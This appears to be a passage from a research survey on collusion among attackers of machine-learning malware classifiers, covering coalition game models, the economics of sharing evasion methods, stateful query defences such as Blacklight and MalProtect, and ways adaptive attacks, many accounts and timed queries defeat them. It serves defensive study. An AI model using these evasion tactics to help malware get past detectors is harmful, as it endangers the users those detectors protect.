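Research on security games began with the placement of guards and patrols, and some of its models let attackers choose whether to cooperate. *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between one defender and two attackers. The defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets, and each attacker can reach only some of the targets. The attackers can work separately and keep what they each earn, or collude and split everything equally. If they collude, each successful attack earns them a bonus ε, which comes out of the defender's payoff.

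If the attackers would earn k₁ and k₂ alone and succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂, then each colluder expects about

(k₁ + k₂ + ε(s₁ + s₂)) / 2.

The better-placed attacker gains nothing from colluding once k₁ − k₂ reaches ε(s₁ + s₂), which is at most 2ε. The defender can therefore prevent collusion by protecting one attacker's targets more than the other's. With a bonus of 1, an attacker who expects 5 alone has no reason to join one who expects 3, because each would get only 5 even if both attacks were certain to succeed. Gholami and colleagues prove the 2ε bound for attackers with symmetric rewards. When rewards are also nearly uniform across targets, they estimate that an imbalance of about 2ε(1 − m/n) is enough, where m is the number of defensive resources and n is the number of targets. A defender who can cover half the targets would need an imbalance of about ε.

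The separate targets fit malware well, since two crews usually attack different victims. The bonus could stand for the benefit of shared evasion knowledge. The equal split fits malware badly, and the defence depends on it. In the example, colluding raises the attackers' total from 8 to 10. If they could agree to give the stronger attacker 6 and the weaker 4, both would be better off than alone, and the defender's imbalance would no longer keep them from colluding. An anti-malware company would also struggle to create the imbalance, because the same classifier usually checks every attacker's files. It could spend more analysts' time on one crew than on another, but it may not know which crews are working together.

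The result still implies that skilled attackers are likely to refuse to pool knowledge on equal terms with novices, because they would give more than they receive. Groups without side payments should therefore tend to form among attackers of similar ability.

People may not follow this logic closely. Gholami and colleagues tested their model with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played a poacher who could attack one of nine areas of a park, and chose whether to collude with a player on the other side. Collusion was harder to break when rewards varied more between areas. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) reports that people were "far from rational" when deciding whether to collude, and that defences based on a model of actual behaviour did better than those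 that assumed rational attackers. The paper draws on research showing that people dislike unequal outcomes, even ones that favour themselves. If criminals do too, a favoured attacker may stay in a partnership that costs them money. However, the participants were not criminals and did not risk prison if a partner talked.

### Coalitions with different skills

Attackers with different skills have a stronger reason to cooperate. *Coalitional Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) presents a model, developed mainly with terrorist groups in mind, in which each attacker has certain skills and can use each skill a limited number of times. Each type of target has a value and requires a particular set of skills. Attackers can form a coalition only if a network of trust or communication connects them, and the coalition chooses the set of attacks with the highest total value that its skills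 allow. The defender can cut links in the network, and tries to minimise the value of the attacks plus the cost of the cuts.

To adapt this to malware, suppose three criminals are linked in a chain. The first has an evasion method that works for three attacks, the second has ransomware that works for five, and the third has access to two company networks. An attack needs all three skills and is worth 10, so none of them can earn anything alone, but together they can carry out two attacks worth 20 in total, since network access runs out first. If the defender can cut either link at a cost of 4, the total loss falls from 20 to 4. But if a second supplier of evasion methods also knows the ransomware author, cutting off the first supplier prevents no attacks, and the defender must instead cut the link between the ransomware author and the access seller.

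Guo and colleagues prove that two separate coalitions C and D never lose by merging, because the merged group can still carry out both coalitions' plans. Formally, v(C ∪ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D), where v is the value of a coalition's best plan. Attackers therefore form the largest coalitions that the network permits. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing which links to cut can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case. Choosing a coalition's best attacks is also NP-hard.

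The proof requires that two attackers with the same skill can use it in as many attacks as their separate limits added together. That is reasonable for weapons or hours of work, but not for an evasion method. If two crews have the same method, and it will last for 1,000 uses before a defender finds it, they have 1,000 uses between them, not 2,000. The model also leaves out the disadvantages of large coalitions, such as a greater risk of informers. Its conclusion that a bigger coalition is always at least as good applies best to criminals who contribute different skills, and poorly to those who all want to use the same method.

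### One attack's output as another's input

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of research on colluding adversaries in machine learning, also look at attackers with different roles. They define collusion as explicit coordination in which adversaries carry out one attack and use its results to improve another. Some cases begin when one adversary plants bad data in the training set, which can make the finished model easier to attack. In the others, which Duddu and colleagues call test-time collusion, both attacks target a finished model, and the first supplies knowledge that the second needs. Four factors describe this knowledge:

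- the quality of the attacker's own data, including any overlap with the model's training data;
- how closely the distribution of that data matches the training data;
- how closely the attacker's surrogate behaves like the target model;
- how closely the surrogate's architecture matches the target's.

Two attacks are likely to combine well if the first improves something the second relies on. Stealing a model's behaviour produces a better surrogate, which makes evasion through transfer more effective, so a model thief can help an evader. An evader can also help a thief. Attackers searching for an evading input usually discard their other queries and the model's answers, but a thief could buy these or share the cost of collecting them. An evader who already has full access to the model gains nothing from a stolen copy and so doesn't need to collude with the thief.

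Duddu and colleagues used the factors to explain collusion in 28 papers on attacks that begin in training and 12 on test-time collusion. They then tested five combinations that earlier work had not explored, all on image classifiers. The table gives one result from each.

| First attack | Second attack | Predicted effect | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Copying the model | Harmful | Copy's agreement with the target fell from 66.6% to 40.1% |
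| Copying the model | Inferring the make-up of the training data | Helpful | Accuracy rose from 70% to 98% or 99% |
| Reconstructing training data | Detecting whether a record was in the training data | Helpful | True positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, then fell to 2.1% with more shared data |
| Reconstructing training data | Inferring a sensitive attribute | Helpful | Area under the ROC curve rose from 69.3% to 74.0% |
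| Reconstructing training data | Inferring the make-up of the training data | Helpful | Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 87.7% |

The results support the predictions, including the one in the first row that the adversaries would have no reason to collude. That row is harder to interpret than the others because poisoning also cut the target's accuracy from about 62% to 34%. The fall in the third row suggests shared data can do harm when it contains errors. Duddu and colleagues think the benefit of extra records levels off while the mistakes in the reconstructions accumulate.

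The large gain in the second row shows the value of information from the target. Both adversaries could query the target, but the baseline attacker trained its models without doing so. The second adversary could have collected this information without a partner, so collusion saved it work but did not let it do anything new.

None of the five tests involves evasion, and Duddu and colleagues concentrate on pairs of different attacks, so two malware authors who trade evasion results are largely outside the framework. One could extend it to them, since successful evasion yields data and better data helps evasion, but Duddu and colleagues do not test this. They also describe their guideline as a heuristic based on correlations. It identifies information that would be useful to someone else, but does not cover whether the owner would want to share it.

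### The risk of exposing a shared method

The main reason to keep an evasion method private is that every use may reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that each use has the same 0.001 chance of exposing the method, and that the method stops working for everyone once exposed. The expected number of uses is then 1/0.001 = 1,000.

An attacker who uses the method 10 times a day can expect it to last for 100 days. If ten such attackers share it, they use it 100 times a day, and it lasts for about 10 days. The expected total is still 1,000 uses, or 100 for each attacker, so sharing creates no value. An owner who gives the method to nine others for free transfers to them 900 of the uses the owner could have had.

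That changes if the method would soon stop working anyway. Suppose the defender retrains the classifier after seven days and the new version catches the method. If q is the chance of exposure per use and N is the largest number of uses that fit into the week, the expected number of uses is

(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ) / q.

| | Expected uses in total | Expected uses per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, no retraining | 1,000 | 1,000 |
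| Ten attackers, no retraining | 1,000 | 100 |
| One attacker, retraining after 7 days | 68 | 68 |
| Ten attackers, retraining after 7 days | 504 | 50 |

With weekly retraining, a lone attacker has time for only 70 uses, so most of the method's potential goes unused. Ten attackers sharing it get more than seven times as many uses in total. The owner loses about 17 uses by sharing, while the other nine gain about 453 between them, so a wide range of prices would leave all ten better off. Frequent retraining therefore reduces what any method is worth but gives its owner more reason to sell it.

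Sharing can also be profitable when one attacker cannot afford the method. If each use is worth one unit of money, a method that costs 300 to develop would be a bad investment for a lone attacker who expects 68 uses before retraining. Ten attackers could pay 30 each and expect 50 uses each. Without retraining, the method would be worth developing alone, but an attacker who doesn't have 300 to spend would still need partners. An attacker who can pay for a method and has enough victims to use it fully gains little from sharing it.

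These figures assume that the risk per use is constant. Ten attackers may reach more varied victims, some with better monitoring, which would raise it. The reduction in queries described in the previous section would be an additional gain, since partners can share the work of finding the method as well as the method itself.

### Trust, free riding, payment and infiltration

The models so far assume that partners keep their agreements. Gholami and colleagues take the equal split as given, and in the model of Guo and colleagues any connected group can cooperate.

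A careless partner does more damage than their share of the uses suggests. If one of the ten attackers has a 0.01 chance of exposing the method with each use and the other nine have a 0.001 chance, the average risk is 0.0019. The expected total falls from 1,000 uses to about 526, and the careless member bears only a tenth of the loss.

Partners who share a method may choose to use it carelessly because each bears only part of the loss if it is exposed. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, an attacker weighed an extra reward of 4 against a detection cost of 20. If that cost consists entirely of losing the method, and ten partners share the loss equally, the attacker who decides bears only 2. For that attacker, the greedier attack is worth making even if detection is certain. A group could agree to use the method sparingly, but members would find it hard to tell who had broken the agreement,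 because exposure may come long after the use that caused it.

Free riding affects the development of methods in a similar way. Each of the ten attackers above would prefer that the other nine pay the 300, since a member who pays nothing still gets 50 uses. If enough of them wait for the others, nobody develops the method. The owner of a method can avoid this by keeping it private and charging a fee to treat customers' files, which also lets the owner limit the number of uses. Criminal services that work this way can lower the costs of cooperation.

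Attackers who pay for help risk being cheated. The seller could take the money and deliver something that doesn't work, or sell the same method to so many customers that it stops working within a day. A buyer can check an altered file by submitting it to the classifier, but that uses up a query and risks exposing the file. A surrogate model is harder to check, since it may be accurate on the seller's examples and poor elsewhere. Criminals can't take a dishonest partner to court, so they have to rely on reputation, small first purchases or a third party who holds the money.

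Finally, a partner may be working for the defender. If each member independently has a 2% chance of being an informer, the chance that a group contains none is 82% for ten members and 36% for fifty. An informer can pass the method to the defender before it has ever failed, so careful use by the other members offers no protection. A defender can also exploit the fear of informers by planting false results or by publicizing that some sellers are undercover investigators.

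## Experiments on queries spread over many accounts

A single operator with many accounts doesn't need to trust any partners. The main risk is that the defender will notice that the accounts are sending related files. Researchers have built defences that look for such relations, mostly to protect image classifiers, though Rashid and Such tested theirs on malware. Some experiments count how many accounts an attack uses up, and others test defences that ignore accounts altogether, but none varies the number of accounts directly.

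### How a stateful defence works

An ordinary classifier judges each file alone and keeps no record of it. A stateful defence sits in front of the classifier and stores past queries, usually in compressed form. It compares each new query with the stored ones using a similarity measure, and raises an alarm when the matches are close enough, or numerous enough, to cross a threshold. It then bans the account, refuses to answer or returns a false label. The idea is that a query attack changes a program step by step, so its queries resemble one another more than unrelated users' queries do.

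Suppose a defence raises an alarm when a new query differs from each of three stored queries in at most two features. An attacker submits ten versions of one program, each with a different harmless feature added, so any two versions differ in exactly two features.

| Who sends the ten queries | History kept per account | One history for all users |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Alarm at the 4th query | Alarm at the 4th query |
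| Five accounts, two versions each of the same program | No alarm | Alarm at the 4th query |
| Five partners, two versions each of their own very different programs | No alarm | No alarm |

In the second row, no account has three earlier versions in its history, so a defence that checks accounts separately raises no alarm. The shared history contains all the versions, so a defence that checks it raises an alarm at the fourth, whichever account sends that version.

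The shared history fails in the third row because nothing in the files links the partners, even if they pool what they learn about the classifier. It would still catch a partner who sent four versions of one program. A shared history therefore defends well against one operator who splits an attack between accounts, but less well against a group whose members work on different programs.

### Histories kept per account

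*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence for image classifiers that keeps a separate query history for each account. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and similar images get similar lists. For each new query, the defence computes the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the defence bans the account and can clear its history. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would cause a false alarm.

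The researchers assumed that a banned attacker would open another account and continue, so they measured the defence by the number of accounts that one successful attack would use up. An attack that follows the boundary between two labels always succeeded eventually, but it took 14,720 queries on average and led to 288 detections. Another, which estimates how small changes affect the classifier's output, also always succeeded, but it took 325,200 queries and led to 6,377 detections.

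In both cases, the defence detected the attack about once every 51 queries. It needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison, so it detected these attacks almost as soon as it could. The attacker therefore got about 50 answers from each account and needed roughly one account for every 50 queries. The defence does not stop an attacker who can obtain that many accounts.

Later attacks needed fewer accounts. The best attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own defence used 97 accounts and succeeded 76% of the time. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested six attacks against the same defence, including four that Chen and colleagues had not tested. The six attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts and succeeded at least 98% of the time. The comparison is rough, because three of them only had to cause any wrong label,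 while Chen and colleagues required a particular one. A malware classifier usually has only two labels, so any error on a malicious file gives the attacker the label they want.

An attacker can avoid losing accounts by waiting for old queries to expire. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the defence stores queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise cause 97 detections would take over a year from one account. With ten accounts, the attacker could use the others while the first one's history expired, which would cut the time to about 40 days. With 97 accounts, the attacker wouldn't need to wait.

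### Account costs in model stealing

Researchers have also estimated how many accounts an attacker needs to steal a model, which means making a working copy of the classifier rather than getting one file misclassified. The studies here concern image classifiers, so their figures are at best a rough guide for malware. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, report that SEAT, a defence from 2021, can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

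That is more accounts than Feng and colleagues needed for one misclassified image, but an attacker has to steal the model only once. If each evading file takes 10 accounts, stealing the model takes fewer accounts overall for seven or more files, provided that files that fool the copy also fool the original. Attackers can also share the stolen model, so ten partners would need to contribute only six or seven accounts each.

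PRADA, another defence against model stealing, measures the distances between one account's queries. It assumes that an honest user's distances follow a normal distribution, and it raises an alarm when they depart too far from one. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can restore this distribution by adding dummy queries. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *D-ADD*, that when a thief queried a classifier with natural images from another collection, PRADA gave the thief's queries only slightly worse scores than honest ones.

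D-ADD keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries and compares their distribution with that of the classifier's training data. If an account looks malicious, D-ADD returns random labels, which spoil the thief's copy of the classifier. Mei and colleagues use a window because some honest users' queries look stranger than some of a thief's, so a detector that judges each query alone raises too many false alarms.

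If an attacker spreads queries over many accounts, each account's window contains few of them, which should make D-ADD's estimates less reliable. Merging the windows of all users would not solve this, because the attacker's queries would barely change the overall distribution. For example, 1,000 queries make up only 0.1% of the million that a service receives in a day. Detecting an unusual distribution therefore requires grouping the attacker's queries together, whereas a defence that searches for similar pairs of queries can ignore accounts.

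### One history for all users

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can always get new accounts, so they built a defence for image classifiers that compares each query with those of every user. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, then uses a one-way function to turn every short run of neighbouring pixels into a number. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the image's fingerprint. A small change to an image affects only a few runs, so most of its fingerprint stays the same. If more than 25 numbers match a stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query.

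Li and colleagues tested it on five attacks and four sets of images. It detected four of the attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries and the fifth, which makes larger changes at first, after 19 to 48. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

They also compared Blacklight with the per-account defence of Chen and colleagues when attackers carry on after each detection:

| | Per-account defence | Blacklight |
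|---|---|---|
| Share of attack queries detected | 1.0% to 1.8% | 68.8% to 99.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 78% to 100% | 0% |

The figures in the first column are low because a defence that waits for 50 queries, raises one alarm and then clears its history can detect at most about 2% of an attack's queries. The comparison is strong evidence against per-account histories, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing histories across accounts, because the two defences also differ in how they measure similarity and how they respond.

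Waiting is also much less useful against a shared history. Blacklight clears its fingerprints periodically, for example once a day, so an attacker could stop after each refusal and resume after the next reset. Li and colleagues found that the fastest attack would then need 1,092 daily resets, or about three years, to send 1,125 queries. More accounts would not speed it up, because Blacklight would refuse a similar query from any account.

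### MalProtect and malware classifiers

Rashid and Such built MalProtect because they expected defences designed for images to fail on malware. Attackers can add many harmless features to malware at once, so successive queries may differ greatly.

MalProtect keeps the latest 10,000 queries from all users and gives each new query six scores, based on four kinds of evidence:

- how few features separate it from the most similar stored query;
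- how many features it has in common with any stored query;
- how many features it has in total, compared first with the training data and then with the stored queries;
- how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it, compared with the same two groups. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress typical inputs and rebuild them, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual input.

Counting shared features helps because every version of the malware must keep the features that do the harm, however many harmless ones the attacker adds. A small model combines the six scores to predict whether an attack is in progress. If it predicts an attack, MalProtect returns the label "malicious" without running the classifier, which looks to the attacker like an ordinary verdict.

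Rashid and Such used two sets of Android apps, AndroZoo and DREBIN, and a set of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. From each they took equal numbers of malicious and benign samples, between 5,560 and 19,696 of each kind. They trained six classifiers with some protection against evasion. Two were neural networks trained to resist altered inputs, two were groups of models that voted, and two were moving target defences, which change which model classifies a query. The attackers started from about 230 malicious samples per data set and saw only the label the classifier gave each query.

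Without a stateful defence, attackers who knew almost nothing about the classifier had an average evasion rate above 70%, and against some classifiers they reached 100%. With MalProtect, the highest rate was about 18%. Attackers who also had the training data did somewhat better:

| Data set | No stateful defence | Feature-distance defence | PRADA | Defence of Chen and colleagues | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
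| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

The feature-distance defence counts how many features differ between two queries. The first column gives the peak average rate without a stateful defence, and the last gives the corresponding result for the better version of MalProtect. The three columns between them give averages over all the classifiers, so small differences between columns mean little. PRADA's 19.3% on the Windows programs overstates how well it worked, because it also flagged many harmless files, while MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone.

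Neither the paper nor its appendices give results by number of accounts. MalProtect stores queries without regard to their senders, so the same queries in the same order should produce the same scores whether they come from one account or fifty.

MalProtect may not succeed mainly because of its query history. When Rashid and Such measured how much each score influenced the decision, the reconstruction error compared with the training data was the most important on every data set. MalProtect can calculate that score for a single query with an empty history. The experiment therefore shows that MalProtect stops these attacks, but not that it does so by linking their queries. An attacker who produced more typical-looking files would weaken this score, and the defence would then depend more on its history.

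Rashid and Such tested an attack in which the attacker had full knowledge of MalProtect and kept the queries different from one another but similar to ordinary ones. The evasion rate did not rise significantly. They could run this test only on the Android data and with only one of the six classifiers.

All these results are for feature vectors, not running programs. Rashid and Such reversed any change that would obviously break a program, and they cite earlier work in which more than 60% of samples altered under similar rules ran as expected. Some of the successful evasions might therefore not correspond to working malware. This affects the rates both with and without MalProtect, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

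### Attacks adapted to the defence

When designers test their own defence, they can miss attacks that others will find. Li and colleagues also tried to defeat Blacklight with attacks that took account of how it worked, and concluded that it was robust, but three years later Feng and colleagues showed that it was not.

Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, another image defence with a shared history, on three sets of images. The six standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight, and their highest success rate against PIHA was 39%. Feng and colleagues then adapted the attacks to exploit the information that a defence reveals when it refuses a query. With the defences still running, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time for every combination of defence and image set.

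Feng and colleagues also tested IIoT-SDA, a per-account defence for malware classification on internet-connected industrial devices. IIoT-SDA arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like the pixels of an image. Its existence casts doubt on Rashid and Such's description of MalProtect as the first stateful defence for malware classifiers. Before adaptation, two of the six standard attacks succeeded against IIoT-SDA more than half the time, one of them in 91% of cases. After adaptation, five of the six succeeded in at least 97% of cases, averaging 455 to 3,924 queries. The experiment limited how far the values in the grid could change, but this doesn't guarantee that the altered grid corresponds to a working program.

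When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by lowering the similarity needed to flag a pair of images, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Against Blacklight and PIHA together, the attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. At typical prices for online image classifiers, the defences added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack.

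Each of these experiments had only one attacker, who got past a shared history without help. Coordination could still save work, because one attacker could find out how the defence reacts and tell the others. In the pooling formula, this adds to the shared part of the work.

Feng and colleagues did not test MalProtect. It may be harder to study from outside than Blacklight, since an attacker cannot easily tell a false "malicious" label from a real one. But with each false alarm, an honest user gets a "malicious" label for a harmless program, whereas a refusal would at least show that something had gone wrong.

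### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Hooda and colleagues studied whether a better similarity measure could avoid these failures. They proved that a better measure can help only up to a point, because any such defence has to trade detection against false alarms.

Their simplest model has a defence that rounds each feature to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm when a query rounds to the same values as an earlier one. Harmless queries are well spread out, each in a cluster around its own point. The attacker takes a natural query and adds random noise with standard deviation β. For a single feature, the theorem states that

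detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false alarm rate),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The term 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the chance that the noise carries a query from the centre of its rounding interval into another one. These are some of the upper limits that the formula gives:

| Spread of the attacker's queries, β | Limit with 1% false alarms | Limit with 10% false alarms |
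|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

In this example, accepting ten times as many false alarms raises the limit by less than six percentage points, while doubling the spread of the queries lowers it by more than 24 points. Having more features helps the attacker, because the noise has to move only one of them. With ten features, β = 0.25 and 1% false alarms, the limit falls from 95.5% to about 63%. Hooda and colleagues' formula for several features uses the chance that all of them move, so it is correct but much looser than it could be.

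A second theorem covers any similarity measure that keeps distances between inputs roughly in proportion. The limit on detection is higher when harmless queries are far apart and lower when the attacker's queries are far apart. Hooda and colleagues tested this on Blacklight and PIHA with up to a million images. In every setting, a higher detection rate came with more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker's queries spread out.

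Spreading queries widely gives the attacker less precise information about the classifier, so the attack usually takes more queries. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an attack that takes about 900 queries against an unprotected classifier takes about 1,500 against one protected by Blacklight. Attackers working together could divide the extra queries among themselves.

The theorems assume random noise on numerical inputs, but many malware features are either present or absent, so the exact limits do not apply to them. The limits depend on how far apart harmless queries are, however, and that is still a warning for malware defences. Unrelated programs often contain the same libraries, and a new version of a program may be almost identical to the last, whereas unrelated photographs rarely match closely.

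### Limits of a shared history

The first limit is how long the history lasts. MalProtect stores the 10,000 most recent queries, so a service that receives a million queries a day would replace the whole history about every 14 minutes. Rashid and Such acknowledge that an attacker could space out queries so that each is discarded before the next arrives. They consider this less practical, because the attacker would need more time and would have to know the size of the history.

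At a million queries a day, though, the delay would be short, because the history would be completely replaced 100 times a day. Rashid and Such found that most successful attacks on their classifiers needed 100 or fewer queries, so an attacker who sent one query each time the history was replaced might finish in about a day. The same approach might take three years against a version of Blacklight that keeps fingerprints for a day. Scores based on similarity to earlier queries would not work against such an attack, but scores that compare a query only with the training data still would.

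Sharing one query history among accounts can make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues considered a history that holds the last 10,000 queries of each account. To avoid being caught, an attacker would have to fill it with junk queries before each expected detection, which would raise the cost of an attack from about $20 to about $1,500. In a shared history of the same size, other customers' queries push out the attacker's at no cost to the attacker.

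The time MalProtect takes to answer a query grows in proportion to the history it stores. With 10,000 stored queries, it can take 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. At a million queries a day, one day's history would take at least 40 seconds to search, and about 460 searches would have to run at once to keep up. Rashid and Such cut the time by up to half with a faster processor, but it still grows in proportion to the history. Blacklight avoids the problem by looking up fingerprints in an index, so its search time hardly depends on the number stored. To work on malware, it would need a similar index for program features.

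Storage is less of an obstacle. Li and colleagues estimate that a million fingerprints take up 2 GB. Rashid and Such give 0.08 MB for 10,000 queries, which seems too low because it allows only 8 bytes per query. Even at one bit per feature, a million AndroZoo queries would take up only 1.25 GB, and a million from DREBIN, which has the most features, about 7.4 GB.

A longer history also causes more false alarms unless the defender makes the similarity test stricter. Suppose two harmless queries have a chance q of looking suspiciously similar, and that the comparisons are independent. A harmless query then sets off an alarm against N stored queries with probability

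1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in ten million, the false alarm rate is 0.1% with 10,000 stored queries but 9.5% with a million. Blacklight's measured rates rise much less as the number of queries grows. Li and colleagues found a rate below 0.1% on test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images, and Feng and colleagues found 0.2% on about a million. At a million queries a day, even 0.2% would mean 2,000 false alarms daily.

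Malware scanners would also receive similar queries from two harmless sources. Thousands of users may submit the same popular installer, but the defender can safely ignore exact copies because an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query to a fixed classifier. Developers who submit each new build of a program are harder to recognise as harmless, because their queries follow the same pattern as an attack. An account's history could help by showing that a developer has submitted versions of the same harmless program for years. A defender might therefore use the query history shared across accounts to find related queries, and the individual account records to decide which of them are suspicious.

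Storing queries also creates a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues warn against keeping users' images for longer than necessary, and store only the shorter encoded version. Blacklight's one-way fingerprints reveal still less. Blacklight adds a secret random value to the calculation and changes it at each reset, so attackers cannot predict the fingerprints. Two companies could therefore compare fingerprints only if they used the same secret value, so an attacker who divides queries between competing scanners leaves each company with only part of the record.

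Finally, a stateful defence can only use the queries it receives, so it misses an attacker who works offline with a surrogate model. It can also miss queries to the many malware classifiers that antivirus companies install on customers' computers. An attacker can buy a copy, disconnect the computer from the internet and test as many files as they like. Some criminal services also offer private testing. The company can prevent offline testing by keeping the classifier on its own servers, but then customers' computers lose that protection whenever they are offline.

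## Experiments on reusing evasion results across attackers

An attacker who has evaded a classifier can share the changes that worked, the finished file, a surrogate model, or knowledge of how the defence operates. Researchers have tested how useful each of these is, but in almost every experiment a single simulated attacker reuses their own results. The exceptions are two studies of image classifiers in which several buyers combine their copies of a model.

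### One set of changes for many programs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that adding the same tiny change to natural images made a neural network mislabel them with high probability. The change also worked well on other networks.

The perturbation for an image is a list of amounts to add to the pixels, but for a program it has to be a list of edits that any malicious file can undergo and still run. Labaca-Castro and colleagues, whose work Ling and colleagues summarise, searched for such a list for Windows malware. They started with edits that leave a program working, then used a greedy search to find a short sequence of them. This search tries every available edit, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats this to choose the next. Malware altered with this sequence evaded the target classifier with high probability.

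Building a universal perturbation takes many queries, so it pays off only if enough programs use it. Suppose, for illustration, that building one takes 3,000 queries, that a fresh search for one program takes 100, and that the shared changes work on a share u of programs. An attacker who tries the shared changes first, and searches only if they fail, expects to need

1 + 100(1 − u) queries.

If the changes work on 90% of programs, the attacker needs an average of 11 queries per program, and after 34 programs the perturbation has saved at least as many queries as it took to find. If they work on 20%, the average is 81 queries, and reaching that point takes 158 programs. A group reaches either number of programs sooner than a lone attacker, but the success rate matters more than the size of the group.

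### Exact reuse and mixed attacks against StratDef

Rashid and Such (2022) tested exact reuse against *StratDef*, their moving target defence, which holds several models and picks one at random to answer each query. The defender first trains many candidates of different types, such as decision trees and neural networks. Some undergo adversarial training, in which the defender adds correctly labelled, altered malware to the training data. The defender then scores the candidates on simulated attacks, keeps the best, and uses a leader-follower game or a simple ranking to set each one's probability of answering. Giving every model the same probability worked less well.

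To test the defence, Rashid and Such trained four surrogate models on the defence's own training data and attacked them with eleven methods. The attacks produced 4,608 altered feature vectors for Android malware and 5,640 for Windows malware. Of these, 1,541 Android vectors and 2,217 Windows vectors came from reusing an identical set of changes. A simulated "universal" attacker used only these reused changes, while a "strong" attacker used the vectors that did best against the models inside the defence.

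StratDef's accuracy against the universal attacker was mostly above 90%. Against the strong attacker, when every input was altered malware, its best accuracy was 100% on Windows but only 52.6% on Android. Exact reuse looks much weaker than a free choice of attacks, at least on Android. However, only the strong attacker's examples were picked for their success, so the comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of reuse.

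The strong attacker also shows how ensembles, which combine several models, cope with a mixture of attacks. These are the shares of altered malware that each defence still flagged under the heaviest attack:

| Defence | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 7% | Slightly higher |
| Majority vote of several models | At most 30% | Over 90% |
| Best models with heavy adversarial training | Over 50% | Over 90% |
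| StratDef, best version | 52.6% | 100% |

The attacks on Android could add and remove features, while those on Windows could only add them, which probably explains most of the difference between the columns. The majority vote failed on Android because many altered programs fooled most of the models at once. Liu and colleagues had found very little transfer between two networks that read raw files, but they did not select their examples for transfer.

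This is evidence about varied attacks rather than cooperation. The strong attacker knew which methods worked best against the defender's models. A group could learn this by comparing results, but the attacker in the experiment was given the information.

The results for adversarial training and StratDef are probably also too favourable. The defender trained on examples from the same kinds of attack it later faced, and used the simulated attackers' data to choose its strategy. As Rashid and Such acknowledge, adversarial training cannot protect against unseen threats. A larger group of attackers is more likely to include someone with a method the defender has never seen.

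### Four moving target defences

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such later compared StratDef with three other moving target defences. They used the three data sets on which they had tested MalProtect, again starting from about 230 malicious samples in each.

| Defence | How it answers | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
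| DeepMTD | Twenty variants of one neural network vote | When the system is idle |
| Morphence | The most confident of four variants of a base model answers | After 1,000 queries |
| MTDeep | One of five neural networks answers | Potentially at every query |
| StratDef | One of several models of different types answers | Potentially at every query |

For comparison, the experiments included three defences that never change: a majority vote, a veto vote (which flags a program if any one model does), and a single neural network with adversarial training.

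Two of the moving target defences, MTDeep and DeepMTD, performed poorly throughout, sometimes no better than the single network. MTDeep's selection method always chose the same model, and DeepMTD's answers hardly varied.

The table gives the average evasion rate over the defences for each kind of attack, with the highest rate in brackets.

| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
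|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reuse of a set of changes | 20% (77%) | 3.3% (14.1%) | 4.7% (21%) |
| Transfer from surrogates trained on the target's answers | 56% (96.3%) | 50.3% (96.1%) | 12.9% (42.3%) |
| Query attack without the training data | 72% (99%) | 90.3% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Query attack with the training data | 84.6% (99%) | 79.6% (100%) | 91% (94%) |

The fairest comparison for exact reuse is a transfer attack by an attacker who also has the training data, because the reused changes came from that attack. This transfer attack evaded the moving target defences more than 55% of the time on DREBIN and mostly more than 80% on AndroZoo. On the Windows data, most defences resisted both the transfer attack and exact reuse, and the transfer attack did well only against the weaker defences.

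Exact reuse fails partly because programs start at different distances from the boundary. In a larger version of the toy classifier, adding menus and a help text might lower every program's total by 2. The classifier flags totals of 3 or more, so a program that starts at 4 would evade it, but a program that starts at 6 would still be flagged with a total of 4.

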